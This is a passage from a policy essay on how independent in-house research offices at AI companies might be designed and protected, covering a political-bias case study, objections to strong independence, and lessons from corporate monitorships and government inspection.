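Next, the general counsel points out that the company has advertised its assistant as politically neutral. Customers or a state attorney general might sue, so the lawyers want to take over the study. Their concern is reasonable, but under the weak design it stops the study, because the lawyers can keep reviewing the draft for as long as the legal risk lasts. In the strong design, the office had announced the test as research before any lawyer was involved. The office's own lawyer can remove privileged passages, and the office can tell readers where material is missing, as METR does. The company would find it hard to hide the 64% anyway, since anyone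 with an account could ask the assistant the same questions.

The company then tries to dismiss the office's head. Under the weak design, it abolishes her post. Under the strong design, the outside directors may still vote to dismiss her, perhaps because the founders persuaded them that she was difficult to work with. A court would probably not reinstate her. But the overseers would have a month to question the directors, and her deputy would release the report on the original date.

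The strong design does well partly because outsiders can easily reproduce this finding. If the office had found that a founder was giving an unreleased model secret instructions, nobody outside could repeat the test. The company could then remove most of the evidence from the published report by claiming privilege or commercial secrecy, and the overseers would have to see the unredacted report to know whether the published version was fair.

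### Objections to strong independence

Engineers may stop talking to researchers who can publish what they hear. *Greater Transparency in Monitor Reports*, by Root Martinez (published under the name Root), sets out the argument that confidentiality encourages employees to speak frankly to a monitor. An in-house researcher who has lunch with the people training a model can learn things they would not tell an investigator they feared. The monitors in the study by Gallo and colleagues were outsiders with power over the company, and violations still fell while they were there, so employees' suspicion did not make the monitors' work useless. But companies with monitors also patented fewer inventions, and the decline persisted after the monitors left.

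A research office could reduce the harm by publishing its conclusions and data while keeping interviews confidential. It should also rely on records where it can, as Cooper's team did at WorldCom. Some loss of trust would remain, so a company might sensibly reserve its strongest protections for the few researchers who study its power. The rest could then work informally with their colleagues.

Other critics think even a well-protected office would do harm by lending legitimacy to a company that outsiders should study instead. The New York lawyers' warning about a facade applies here, and Root Martinez fears that monitorships could become "costly symbols of accountability". A company could point to its independent office whenever a legislator proposed a real inspection.

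These critics are right about market share and lobbying, where an in-house office can add little beyond releasing data. The office is much more useful for studying leaders' control over unreleased models, which outsiders have no way to study. The company could limit the false comfort by requiring the office to list the subjects it has not examined and the records it could not get. If the office never finds anything uncomfortable, legislators should treat that as a reason to have someone else investigate.

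The opposite worry is that giving outsiders the power to inspect AI companies would make the state too powerful. People have made this complaint about corporate monitors for years. *Someone to Watch Over Me* (Reisinger, 2007) examined 28 agreements and described monitors as secretive, costly and able to cripple a company. At the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, a monitor appointed over securities fraud uncovered unrelated antitrust violations, and the chief executive lost his job. The discovery may have served the public, but it shows that an inspection can move well beyond its original subject.

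The government's own auditors told Congress in *Corporate Crime* (Larence, 2009) that prosecutors had followed the rules for selecting monitors, but that the Justice Department could have better explained its role in disputes between monitors and companies. The department's May 2025 memo responds to such complaints with fee caps and meetings at least twice a year between the company, the monitor and the government, partly to prevent "monitor overreach".

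The use of monitors also varies with politics. Gallo and colleagues describe an ad hoc element in prosecutors' decisions that partly reflects the leanings of the administration in office. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) reports that the share of settlements with either a monitor or a duty to report on progress was 69% in 2021, 23% in 2023 and 52% in 2024. These swings took place under one president, so a change of administration cannot explain them all. Such swings make it hard for a company to predict whether it will face a monitor.

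Government inspection is riskier for an AI company than for a mining company, because a government that could inspect an assistant's political answers might press the company to change them in the government's favour, or open an inquiry after the company refused a contract. Congress could reduce this risk by letting inspectors read and report but not order changes to a model, by specifying in law which subjects they may inspect, and by allowing the company to challenge a demand in court. It could also give access to accredited researchers instead of officials, as the European Union has done for large online platforms.

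None of these features would fully restrain an administration willing to ignore the law, as the firing of the inspectors general showed. The most sensitive records are the logs of what founders ask unreleased models to do, because intelligence agencies would want them as much as researchers would. Inspectors should read those logs on the company's premises and not take copies.
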